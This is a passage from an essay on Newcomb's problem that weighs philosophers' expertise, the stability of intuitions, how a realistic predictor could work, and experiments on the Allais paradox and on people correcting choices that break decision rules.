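Horvath and Wiegmann reported a broader test in 2021. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, and varied the presentation of each in a different way that should not matter. In one, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and participants read either that the five would be saved or that the fisherman would be killed. Across all five scenarios, the changes influenced both groups. They influenced lay people somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease wording had a clear effect on the philosophers, while the wording of the shark story had a clear effect only on the lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann take this as a sign that philosophers have an advantage in some cases, though nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone. Even this limited conclusion is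 tentative, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another when the two groups hardly differ.

Someone can also be as easily swayed as everyone else and still be right more often. Suppose a change of wording moves both a doctor's and a patient's estimate of a risk by ten points. The doctor's estimates may be closer to the truth under either wording, because she knows more medicine. Tests of order and wording would not detect this advantage, because they measure how easily judgements move.

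To tell whether decision theorists judge better than other people, researchers need some way of knowing the right answers. In *Expert or Esoteric?* (2020), Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared philosophers with other academics on what counts as knowledge. According to Stich and Machery's *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), the two experiments had 1,174 and 947 participants, and philosophers attributed knowledge differently from academics in every other field. The philosophers might have noticed something about knowledge that the others missed, or they might have acquired a professional habit. Decision theorists' preference for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem could likewise come from either insight or habit.

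These studies all concern ethics or epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and none put Newcomb's problem to decision theorists. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2018) argues for investigating philosophers' expertise one area at a time instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. By that standard, the results from ethics give decision theorists reason for caution but don't prove that they make the same errors. More evidence may come soon from a study of philosophers' intuitions by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe. Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* in July 2026 that they were recruiting participants, but he did not list the thought experiments.

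### How unstable lay intuitions are

The expertise defence would matter less if lay intuitions were sounder than the early experiments suggested. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, says that he expected intuitions to vary greatly and that the evidence has proved him wrong. Several reported differences between cultures, and between men and women, disappeared in later studies. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, note that some early studies fell short of today's standards for sample size and statistical reporting.

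Knobe's most relevant example is the question of whether people could have free will if earlier events determined everything they did. In a large study across many countries, 47% of participants said yes and 53% said no, and the division was much the same in every region. If the question has one right answer, about half of the participants in each region were wrong. Newcomb's problem may divide people in the same way, because something common to human minds makes both arguments attractive. If so, the division would be stable, but we could not tell from its stability which half was right.

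Stich and Machery accuse Knobe of cherry-picking in an earlier paper that made the same claim about demographic groups. Knobe had cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants, and they compiled a long table of other studies that did find differences by culture, age, gender or personality. Some of these studies were large, including one with 2,426 participants on whether a ship remains the same ship after its parts are replaced. The safest conclusion is probably that many lay intuitions vary less than philosophers feared and some vary a good deal.

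Knobe also separates instability from inconsistency. An intuition is unstable if different groups or situations produce different answers to exactly the same question. The disease cases show inconsistency, because people give conflicting answers to two descriptions of the same choice. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025), he contrasts effects of wording, which have held up, with effects of subtle cues in the surroundings, which have not. Sensitivity to wording is therefore the flaw with the best evidence behind it, and philosophers appear to share it.

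### Whether anyone could have learned the answer

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein described when it is reasonable to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs the professional notices really do go with particular outcomes. The professional also needs long practice with prompt feedback on whether her judgements were right.

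Bach (2019), in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, summarises research in which experienced weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players outperform novices, while psychiatrists, financial advisers and long-term political forecasters generally do not. Researchers attribute the difference to the direct feedback that the first three groups get while learning.

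Newcomb's problem meets neither condition. Decision theorists' training does not include repeatedly facing the choice with a real, excellent predictor. Even if it did, they would mostly learn how often one-boxers and two-boxers get the million, which they already know from the description of the problem. Two-boxers concede that one-boxers leave richer, so the winnings would not be feedback on which choice is rational.

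Decision theorists do get prompt feedback on other kinds of judgement. A student who writes that CDT recommends taking one box in the standard case will lose marks and learn from it. If she writes that taking one box is *rational*, the feedback depends on her teacher's view. Her training should therefore make her reliable about what each theory implies, and about whether the theories give different recommendations in a new case, but it gives her much less opportunity to find out that her verdict on the boxes was wrong.

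As his title indicates, Bach denies that studies of other occupations undermine philosophers' standing as experts. The comparison might mislead, since mathematicians become skilled without feedback from the world and can check each other's proofs instead. Decision theorists can likewise check the causal theorist's proof that two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. But the proof assumes that one should use the same probability of the million for both acts, and they can't check that premise in the same way.

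### Why most specialists take both boxes

If decision theorists didn't learn from feedback that two-boxing is correct, something else must explain why 35 of the 45 who took a side in the 2020 survey favoured it.

Decision theorists may understand the problem better than other people do. This would help to explain why they differ from the public, some of whom think that their choice affects the prediction. It explains less convincingly why they differ from other philosophers who know the problem, who split much more evenly. It is also unlikely that all ten one-boxing specialists misread a one-paragraph problem. A two-boxer could say that specialists understand it more deeply, and see more clearly why news about the boxes is not a reason to act. That may be so, but only someone who already agrees with her about the boxes can count this as understanding.

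Teaching could produce the same majority for two-boxing whether or not two-boxing is right. A student typically meets Susan's smoking decision alongside Newcomb's problem, learns to see the two as alike, and eventually finds two-boxing natural. *Forming Impressions*, a series of posts on expertise in intuition, describes much of philosophy as "philosophers talking each other into what they consider to be better intuitions", and says this can happen without anyone counting as an expert. The new intuitions may often be better, but an error could spread through the same conversations, and the student would feel just as sure of it.

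Specialists may also have been two-boxers before they specialised. People who find the causal argument compelling may enjoy a field that takes it seriously, while people who think the answer is obviously one box may decide that the field is a waste of time. Assuming a starting split of 56 to 44, as among philosophers in general, two-boxers would have to be almost three times as likely as one-boxers to go into decision theory for selection alone to produce the specialist majority. That is a strong effect, but selection may explain only part of the majority. If two-boxers were one and a half times as likely to specialise, about 66% of new specialists would already be two-boxers, and about a third of the others would have to change their minds to bring the total to 78%.

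Finally, some specialists may defer to their colleagues. Unlike teaching, deference can leave a person's intuitions unchanged. Someone who still feels drawn to taking one box may report that she favours taking two, reasoning that so many able people are unlikely to be wrong. This is often a sensible way to form an opinion, but an outsider then learns very little from her answer beyond what he has already learned from her colleagues' answers.

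A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may be true of the same person. They apply equally to the one-boxing majority on LessWrong, whose members may have understood something that philosophers missed or may just be deferring to Yudkowsky.

### How much a majority of 35 to 10 is worth

The explanations matter because they affect how many separate opinions the 45 specialists represent. Suppose that exactly one answer is rational and that each specialist has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The probability of the votes they cast is then:

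- 0.6³⁵ × 0.4¹⁰ if two-boxing is right
- 0.4³⁵ × 0.6¹⁰ if one-boxing is right

Dividing the first by the second gives (0.6 ÷ 0.4)²⁵, or 1.5²⁵, which is about 25,000. This ratio depends only on the margin of 25 votes. Someone who began with no opinion should then think the odds are about 25,000 to 1 in favour of two-boxing.

Now suppose that the specialists formed three groups, each of which took its answer from one influential teacher, and that the teachers were divided two to one. The margin is a single vote, so the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and someone who began undecided should be 60% confident in two-boxing. The calculation is also very sensitive to how reliable each person is:

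| Assumption | Odds in favour of two-boxing |
|---|---|
| 45 independent specialists, each right 60% of the time | about 25,000 to 1 |
| 45 independent specialists, each right 51% of the time | about 2.7 to 1 |
| Three independent voices, split 2 to 1, each right 60% of the time | 1.5 to 1 |
| 45 independent specialists, each right 40% of the time | about 1 to 25,000 |

In the last row, training has made people slightly worse than a coin toss, and their agreement is strong evidence that they are wrong.

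Forty-five people count as only about three independent voices if the average correlation between any two of them is about 0.32. This follows from a standard formula for the effective size of a sample whose members resemble each other, 45 ÷ (1 + 44 × r), where r is that average correlation. Nobody has measured how strongly decision theorists' errors about Newcomb's problem are correlated, but decision theorists read the same papers and often learned from the same people.

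The calculation can mislead badly when applied to public polls. About two-thirds of the 24,000 people who answered Veritasium's poll were one-boxers, a margin of roughly 8,000 votes. If each viewer had an independent 51% chance of being right, the odds in favour of one-boxing would be at least 10^100 to 1. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, because thousands of viewers could easily have made the same mistake after watching the same channel. Decision theorists are less likely to have misread the problem, but they could all be relying on the same mistaken argument.

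## What payoffs show, and versions of the problem that could be run

Payoffs may look like a better test of who is right about Newcomb's problem than the number of decision theorists on each side. When the predictor is very accurate, nearly all one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and nearly all two-boxers leave with $1,000. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "Why ain'cha rich?" They argue that if taking both boxes is rational, the people who do it should end up with more money.

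### The same winnings, sorted two ways

It is easier to see what the two sides disagree about if the predictor is only fairly good. Suppose it is right 60% of the time, and that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both. Of the one-boxers, 600 find the million and 400 find nothing, so they average $600,000. Of the two-boxers, 400 get $1,001,000 and 600 get $1,000, so they average $401,000. The table sorts the same 2,000 people by what was in the opaque box:

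| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 600 people, $1,000,000 each | 400 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 400 people, $0 each | 600 people, $1,000 each |
| Average | $600,000 | $401,000 |

Among people with full boxes, two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead of one-boxers, and the same is true among people with empty boxes. Two-boxers do worse overall only because fewer of them had a full box. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It also occurs in medicine, where a hospital that takes the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than its rival and still do better with patients at every level of sickness. A patient choosing between the two should compare how well each does with people as sick as she is, since her choice doesn't change how sick she already was. Two-boxers think the same reasoning applies to the boxes. One-boxers can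 answer that a patient usually knows how sick she is before she chooses, whereas a person facing the boxes has no better clue to their contents than her own choice.

Both sides accept every figure in the table. If someone ran the game with a million real people, each side would expect the same results and interpret them as it does now. One-boxers look at the averages because they want to know how people who choose as they do usually fare, while two-boxers compare people whose boxes had the same contents because they want to know what difference their choice makes.

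David Lewis, a two-boxer, traced the disagreement to two kinds of "if". Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes him as saying that one-boxers reason "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers reason that they would be a thousand dollars poorer if they took only one. Both thoughts can be true of the same person. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. He thought one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded", and that two-boxers can consistently hold that this proves nothing while one-boxers consistently hold that it proves a great deal.

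Philosophers often credit Lewis, as well as Allan Gibbard and William Harper (who gave an early statement of CDT), with the sharper reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. If a rich eccentric pays people to be foolish, their wealth isn't evidence that they are wise. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) thinks this reply misdescribes the problem, and he doubts that the three meant it. The predictor pays people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and a predictor that looked for irrationality would make it a different problem. The reply also assumes that one-boxing is irrational, so it gives no reason to anyone who doubts that. Greene would prefer causal theorists to admit that rational people can end up worse off, without blaming the predictor.

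### Judging theories by their results

Greene doesn't think that the winnings vindicate EDT either. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor has again provided the million only for people it expects to leave the $1,000. Followers of EDT, like those of CDT, take both boxes when they can see inside, so they usually find no million. Someone who would leave the $1,000 whatever she saw usually finds the million. If higher winnings vindicated a decision theory, this case would count against EDT.

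He proposes to take the question seriously and judge decision theories by how well people do when they use them. The model is a drug trial, in which researchers vary the treatment, hold other things fixed and see who recovers. For decision theory these trials are thought experiments, whose results follow from the description of the case. But one can run more than one trial on the same boxes:

| What the experimenter does | Best result, opaque box | Best result, both boxes transparent |
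|---|---|---|
| Varies what people do, with the predictions held fixed | take both | take both |
| Records how people fare after each act, and leaves the predictions alone | take one | take both |
| Varies people's decision theories before the predictor examines them | take one | take one |

Holding the predictions fixed gives CDT's advice, while simply recording how people fare gives EDT's. Greene favours varying the theories. On his approach Susan should still smoke, because neither her decision nor her theory affects the lesion. He thinks this is a better explanation than saying that smoking is intuitive.

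The main difficulty is choosing what to compare. Greene compares theories because false beliefs, bad luck and lack of ability can all keep a person from her goals, and it would be odd if her rationality were one more obstacle. This is an intuition about a principle, and although many people will find it attractive, a two-boxer can reject it. She may say that having a certain theory can be profitable, just as having a certain surname can be, without making it rational to act on the theory.

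It also matters when the trial begins. Greene starts it when a person could adopt a theory, which in the usual story is before the prediction. If the predictor had made its prediction before she was born, no theory she adopted could affect the boxes, and he says that a trial starting earlier would test whatever produced her, not her own rationality. But a woman who first hears of the game when the boxes are in front of her is also too late to affect them. She can learn from the trial which theory it would have been good to hold before the prediction. She still has to decide whether that is a reason to give up $1,000 now.

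Earlier theories of this type have the same problem with timing. David Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan if it was the best plan at some earlier time, but he didn't say which time. Edward McClennen's version applies only to people who actually made a resolution beforehand, so it doesn't help anyone who had no warning. Christopher Meacham asks which strategy you would have chosen before you had any evidence. Which boxes you should take then depends on how likely you would have thought it that the prediction hadn't been made yet. Greene finds none of the three entirely satisfactory.

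Finally, someone has to decide which cases count. Greene excludes cases like one where a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, because the payoff depends on the theory itself and not on what people do or are expected to do. Even so, he suspects that no theory does best in all the cases he allows.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, compares CDT and EDT from the position of a policymaker who could impose either theory on a whole population. Suppose people's beliefs are accurate and the predictor is accurate enough that followers of EDT take one box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when everyone switches from EDT to CDT. On average, each person gains $1,000 from the switch and loses Δ × $1,000,000. CDT therefore gives the better result if Δ is less than 0.001, and EDT does if Δ is greater.

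The predictor's accuracy alone doesn't determine Δ. A predictor that relies on age, sex and education may be right quite often, but changing people's theories alters none of these, so Δ is zero and the causal theorists come out $1,000 ahead. If the predictor watches people's eye movements or brain activity, it may detect the change, and Δ could be close to 1. The length of the trial also matters, because a predictor that uses age and education but keeps its records up to date would soon find that everyone now takes both boxes and stop putting in the million.

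### A predictor that uses ordinary statistics

Most versions of the story don't explain how the predictor works. Neal offers an explanation and argues that it requires no magic. He lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, many of which close loopholes. The predictor must be part of the physical world and unable to see the future. Participants need ample time to think after it has filled the boxes, since their earlier thoughts might have influenced the prediction. They play only once and care only about the money. Some must be people who would take one box, and others people who would take both. A group of perfectly rational people wouldn't qualify, because they would all choose alike and predicting their choices would take no skill.

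The predictor sorts people into categories. It might use sixteen, based on whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. One-boxing only has to be more common in some categories than in others, as almost any habit is. The facts that define the categories don't have to cause it.

One of Neal's examples has just two categories. The larger contains 80% of people, of whom 5% would take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, of whom 55% would. If the predictor always goes with the majority in a category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it can predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 14% of the larger:

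- one-boxers correctly predicted: (0.139 × 0.04 + 0.11) ÷ 0.15, or about 77%
- two-boxers correctly predicted: (0.861 × 0.76) ÷ 0.85, or about 77%

At 77% accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000, so dividing the population into two rough groups is enough to make EDT and CDT conflict.

The predictor has to know how common one-boxing is in each category, and people's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money. Neal's solution is to deceive a large sample of people. The experimenters tell them that the predictor has already achieved a certain accuracy, bribe others to pose as past winners, and record what the sample chooses. If the predictor couldn't reach the claimed accuracy with the resulting data, they try a lower figure on new people, and repeat this until the data support the claim. They can then run the game honestly.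 The method would take ample funds and, as Neal says, "flexible ethical principles".

The hardest condition to meet is that the predictor's accuracy must still seem right to a participant after she has considered everything she knows about herself. This condition failed for the philosophy student who could work out that her box was empty. If a participant doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on a gene or the size of her brain, the overall accuracy applies to her. Many cases fall between these two. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, but a participant who knows she belongs to a category containing a fifth of the population, and knows little about how people choose, should estimate its accuracy for her at 63%. That is still well over 50.05%, the accuracy above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

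A real person also knows what she has been thinking. If an unusual argument for two-boxing has just occurred to her, she may doubt that someone who knows only her height and schooling could have foreseen it. Neal calls such private knowledge the biggest threat to his scheme. The predictor can reduce the threat by using narrow categories and keeping them secret, but Neal doesn't claim this would always work.

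### Doubts that the problem can occur

Other philosophers have doubted that anyone could face a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal quotes Ahmed's description of it as "a science-fictional situation" that no real person has faced or ever will. J. L. Mackie went further in 1977 and held that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the story to mean. José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and concluded that none qualifies. In 2018 he issued a challenge to anyone who thinks Newcomb's problem refutes evidential approaches, asking them to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

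Neal meets much of this challenge. He gives a mechanism, and he proves that a participant who has no information distinguishing one category from another should accept the predictor's overall accuracy as its accuracy in her own case. He hasn't shown that an actual person, with all she knows about herself, would be in that position. He agrees with Ahmed that nobody is likely to run the game, for reasons of cost and ethics, but he claims we can easily *imagine* it happening without anything fantastic, and that this is enough to make it fair to ask what to do.

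Ellery Eells objected on more principled grounds. He argued that a factor such as a lesion can affect what a rational person wants and believes, but not which decision rule she follows. If she knows her own wants and beliefs, her choice gives her no further evidence about that factor, and EDT and CDT agree. Neal replies that this holds only if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory. Many careful people have made such mistakes for decades, whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem.

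### From one smoker to a whole city

Neal wants to persuade one-boxers, and he starts from the case of Susan, where nearly everyone agrees with him that she should smoke. He changes the story so that she can't infer from her taste for cigarettes whether she has the lesion before she decides. In his version, everyone enjoys smoking and knows the facts, and the lesion affects only which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason like causal theorists and smoke. EDT then seems to imply that Susan should abstain, but Neal thinks she should still smoke.

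He adds that, under EDT, she should pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which strikes him as clearly irrational. EDT implies this only if her willingness to pay is itself evidence that she lacks the lesion, roughly as strong as abstaining would be. Otherwise, under EDT, she should abstain and save the money.

His next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. Take the adults of Toronto. Participants learn that either 80% of them would take one box or 80% would take both, but not which. If one-boxers are the majority, the predictor puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves every opaque box empty. Suppose you think the two possibilities equally likely and regard yourself as a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, the probability that one-boxers are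 the majority becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, it falls to 0.2 if you take both. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, but your choice doesn't cause other people in Toronto to choose as you do. Neal points out that nobody can ask the two-boxers why they aren't rich. Everyone in the city has the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

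This case is clever because it removes the taunt but keeps the evidence. A person who takes one box only because one-boxers end up richer than the two-boxers around them has no reason to do so in Toronto. But the taunt comes back if we compare people across many cities of equal size, half with an 80% majority of one-boxers and half with an 80% majority of two-boxers. One-boxers then average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers are $1,000 ahead within every city. The cities play the same role as the full and empty boxes in the table for the 60% predictor. Someone who thought the overall averages were the right comparison there can think so here too, and Neal faces the same difficulty as Greene in choosing a comparison.

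Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading, diet and ancestry. A predictor guesses each person's choice and is right 80% of the time, but you don't know whether it uses church membership, library loans, restaurant bills or bowling scores. He argues that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected to the prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes, whatever the connection was. He concludes that you should take both even without knowing the connection.

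Ahmed rejects this step because your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before you learn the connection. You therefore face two different problems before and after learning it, and may reasonably act differently in them. He says it begs the question against EDT to assume that the evidence makes no practical difference unless your beliefs about causes also change.

### Whether the realistic story corrects intuition

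Neal could be right that people who hear about church lists and bowling scores will see that they should take both boxes, but he reports no survey of this. If they did change their minds, it would matter why they did so.

Some people who changed their minds would be correcting a mistake. Suppose someone takes one box because of the small doubt Ninan described, that her choice might somehow affect what is in the box. She has little reason for that doubt when the predictor is only a person with a library catalogue. If her credence that her choice has such an effect fell below one in a thousand, then according to CDT she should take both boxes. Changing her mind would be an improvement by anyone's standards, because her belief about the case would be more accurate.

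Others might switch because they no longer believe the prediction applies to them. Someone could easily think that their bowling score can't be used to predict their decision, and EDT and CDT would then no longer disagree about what that person should do. The realistic versions also have less accurate predictors. If Nozick was right that people would take both boxes against a predictor with 60% accuracy, the lower accuracy alone could change some answers.

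That leaves a person who accepts that her choice is good evidence about the box but has no effect on it, and who now finds two-boxing obviously right. Her new intuition is about a clearer case, and it may well be better because she has less to misunderstand. But Neal supports it only with the smoking verdict and the principle that you should do what you would do if you learned the full causal story. Ahmed denies that the principle applies, and a person who felt sure of one-boxing before could feel just as sure of it in the Toronto case. Neal expects that some people will and attributes this to quasi-magical thinking, as Shafir and Tversky did, whereas a one-boxer would say they are being consistent.

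### When the predictor has to run a copy of you

Statistics of this kind can't produce a nearly perfect predictor. A person's decision may depend on whether she remembers a particular event, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that the predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thinking in detail to be right 9,999 times in 10,000.

He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulated person is then conscious too, and while you are deliberating you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the original. If you are the original, taking one box costs you $1,000, as usual. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to put the million in the box. Suppose the two are equally likely and that you want the original to do well either way. Under CDT, one-boxing is better by

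0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

So CDT, like EDT, recommends one-boxing if you think there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that you are the simulation.

CDT recommends both boxes again if simulations aren't conscious, because you then know you are the original. It also does so if you wouldn't care about the original on finding that you were the simulation, because only the case in which you are the original then matters to you. Neal thinks that such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the original's. He grants that the scenario may not count as a Newcomb problem, because you can't be sure that you are choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes. The scenario may also be impossible to set up, since quantum physics forbids an exact copy of a person's physical state and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would decide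 in the same way. A predictor could copy a computer program exactly, but Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for a program is also the right choice for a human being.

Lewis called simulation by a replica the predictive process par excellence. Yet in a passage Price quotes, he said he would take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". Neal finds it strange that Lewis didn't ask whether he might be the replica.

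Neal's two verdicts together fit the common feeling that it matters whether the predictor is almost certain to be right. Nozick thought this crucial, though raising the accuracy from 60% to near certainty doesn't change the usual advice of either standard theory. If modest predictors use statistics and nearly perfect ones use simulations, a causal theorist has a reason to treat them differently. Price reaches a similar division by proposing that our beliefs about causes should follow the evidence our own acts give us. On his view, one-boxing is right in the most supernatural versions because causation itself is strange there, while followers of EDT should two-box in realistic cases. Few people who feel that extreme accuracy matters are likely to have had either argument in mind, so the fit only weakly supports those arguments.

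### Experiments that paid money

No known laboratory study has used a working predictor to fill the boxes and let participants keep what they found, though one may exist. Shafir and Tversky's program was fictitious. Naito and Shirado (2026) ran the largest paid experiments so far, reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. They told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, but no system made any prediction.

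Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if the AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would take it alone. Naito and Shirado said nothing about how accurate the AI was. In their first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 who believed a random wheel had determined its contents. In a second study with 601 people, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the supposed AI, and 15% did with a random device. Mentioning a prediction clearly made a difference. But with a random device, both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, so a fair number of people gave up a dollar for reasons outside both theories.

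Naito and Shirado conclude that AI prediction moves people from causal towards evidential reasoning, but their own data cast some doubt on this. If a participant believes the AI's accuracy is R, then under EDT Box B alone is worth 3R dollars and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − R), so taking Box B alone is better only when R is above two-thirds. After choosing, participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. Some participants must have given higher figures, but one-boxers' estimates didn't differ significantly from two-boxers'. Many of the one-boxers were therefore probably not following EDT, at least not with the probabilities they reported.

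One-boxing also lowered earnings in these experiments. Naito and Shirado estimate the loss at between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on what the AI was supposed to have predicted. Those figures match a simple calculation in which about 43% of people gave up a dollar, which was a quarter of the $4 on offer when Box B was full and all of the money on offer when it was empty. Because there was no real prediction, the contents of Box B had no connection with anyone's choice, and leaving Box A behind could only lose money.

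## Tests that could separate sound judgement from error

Experiments with real money show what people choose, but people can choose hastily and later change their minds. Economists and psychologists have therefore shown people that their choices break a rule of rational choice and asked whether they want to change them. Someone who changes her choices was probably mistaken by her own standards, while someone who keeps them may reject the rule. The best-known experiments use two pairs of lotteries that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. These lotteries involve no predictor, so EDT and CDT agree about them, but the experiments show how such a test works and what can go wrong with it.

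### Savage's second thoughts

In a common version of the Allais problem, with dollars in place of his francs, you choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk losing a certain million, but if they will probably win nothing anyway, they would rather try for the bigger prize. Each choice seems sensible, but no way of valuing the prizes gives both A and D the higher expected value. Let u(1), u(5) and u(0) be what the three prizes are worth to you. A is better than B if

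u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0).

Taking 0.89 × u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

Comparing C with D gives exactly the same condition, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C.

The statistician Leonard Savage had built a theory of rational choice that requires this. When he first met Allais's problem he broke his own theory, and then he convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

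| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you choose, so Savage thought they should make no difference to the choice. Economists call this rule the independence axiom, or in Savage's version the sure-thing principle. If you cover the last column, which shows those tickets, A and B look just like C and D. Savage therefore switched from D to C and wrote, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." Allais did not think Savage's original preference was an error, because the last column is part of what makes the million certain in A, and a reasonable person may value certainty.

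In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would change their minds as Savage had. They gave 29 people a version of the problem. Those who broke the rule then read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern, but the prizes were imaginary and the sample was very small.

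Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two larger experiments that found the same persistence. In one, 147 volunteers chose with real money at stake. At first 60 broke the rule, and 61 did after reading the arguments, but many individuals had switched. Of the 60 who had broken the rule, 32 obeyed it after reading the case for it, and of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 broke it after reading the case against. An experimenter who had presented only Savage's argument would have seen more than half of the rule-breakers switch, and might have concluded that they had been mistaken.

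Reconsidering also changed how people broke the rule. Before the arguments, about as many people chose B and C, or their equivalents, as chose A and D, which is Allais's pattern. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 rule-breakers had Allais's pattern. Nobody has offered a good argument for choosing B and C, so most of those choices were probably careless, and people dropped many of them when they reconsidered. But the volunteers had read an argument for Allais's pattern and none for the reverse, which would have pushed the results in the same direction.

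### Endorsing a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a conclusion closer to Savage's in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, whether they wanted each of six rules to make choices for them. One was independence, and another was transitivity, the rule that if you choose one lottery over a second, and the second over a third, you should choose the first over the third. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants had to judge each rule in general, without knowing the prizes. Their answers could affect their earnings, because a rule they accepted might later pick the lottery that paid them. The researchers also included the opposite of each rule to check that people would not accept just any rule.

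Participants next made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from experiments in which people had broken the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule and about 10% accepted its opposite. But people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When participants resolved a conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the choices that people changed as mistakes, though they don't claim that breaking these rules is always a mistake.

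The results for independence are less clear. The table includes a second experiment with 500 people recruited online, but leaves out the few cases in which people changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed both the rule and their choices.

| Rule accepted and broken | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
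| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Online participants were as ready to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Perhaps they just felt bound by whatever rule they had accepted. The comparison is imperfect, since only a quarter of participants accepted the opposite rule, and those who did tended to have understood the instructions less well. Still, it gives little reason to think that the participants had recognised independence as a requirement of reason.

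Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found only two rules for which people corrected themselves reliably more often than they did for the rule's opposite. These were transitivity and the rule that if you would pick a lottery from a set of three, you should also pick it when one of the others is no longer available. They then tested the second rule on 451 new people. Those who had accepted and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite.

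Some of the disagreement with Slovic and Tversky therefore comes from averaging over rules that people regard differently. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the designs also differ. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to endorse a rule in the abstract before they met a conflict, while Slovic and Tversky confronted them with the conflict directly. People who endorse an abstract rule don't yet know what following it will make them give up, and they may later follow it to be consistent. If they instead read an argument about their own choice, they can see exactly what the rule requires, but may feel that the experimenter wants them to accept the argument. Slovic and Tversky also gave people the case for breaking the rule, which Nielsen and Rehbeck did not.

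Keeping a conflict also doesn't show that someone rejects the rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest at one point that people reject independence, and at another that people may find it too complicated to notice they have broken it. Some participants may also have been tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, though chance could explain the difference.

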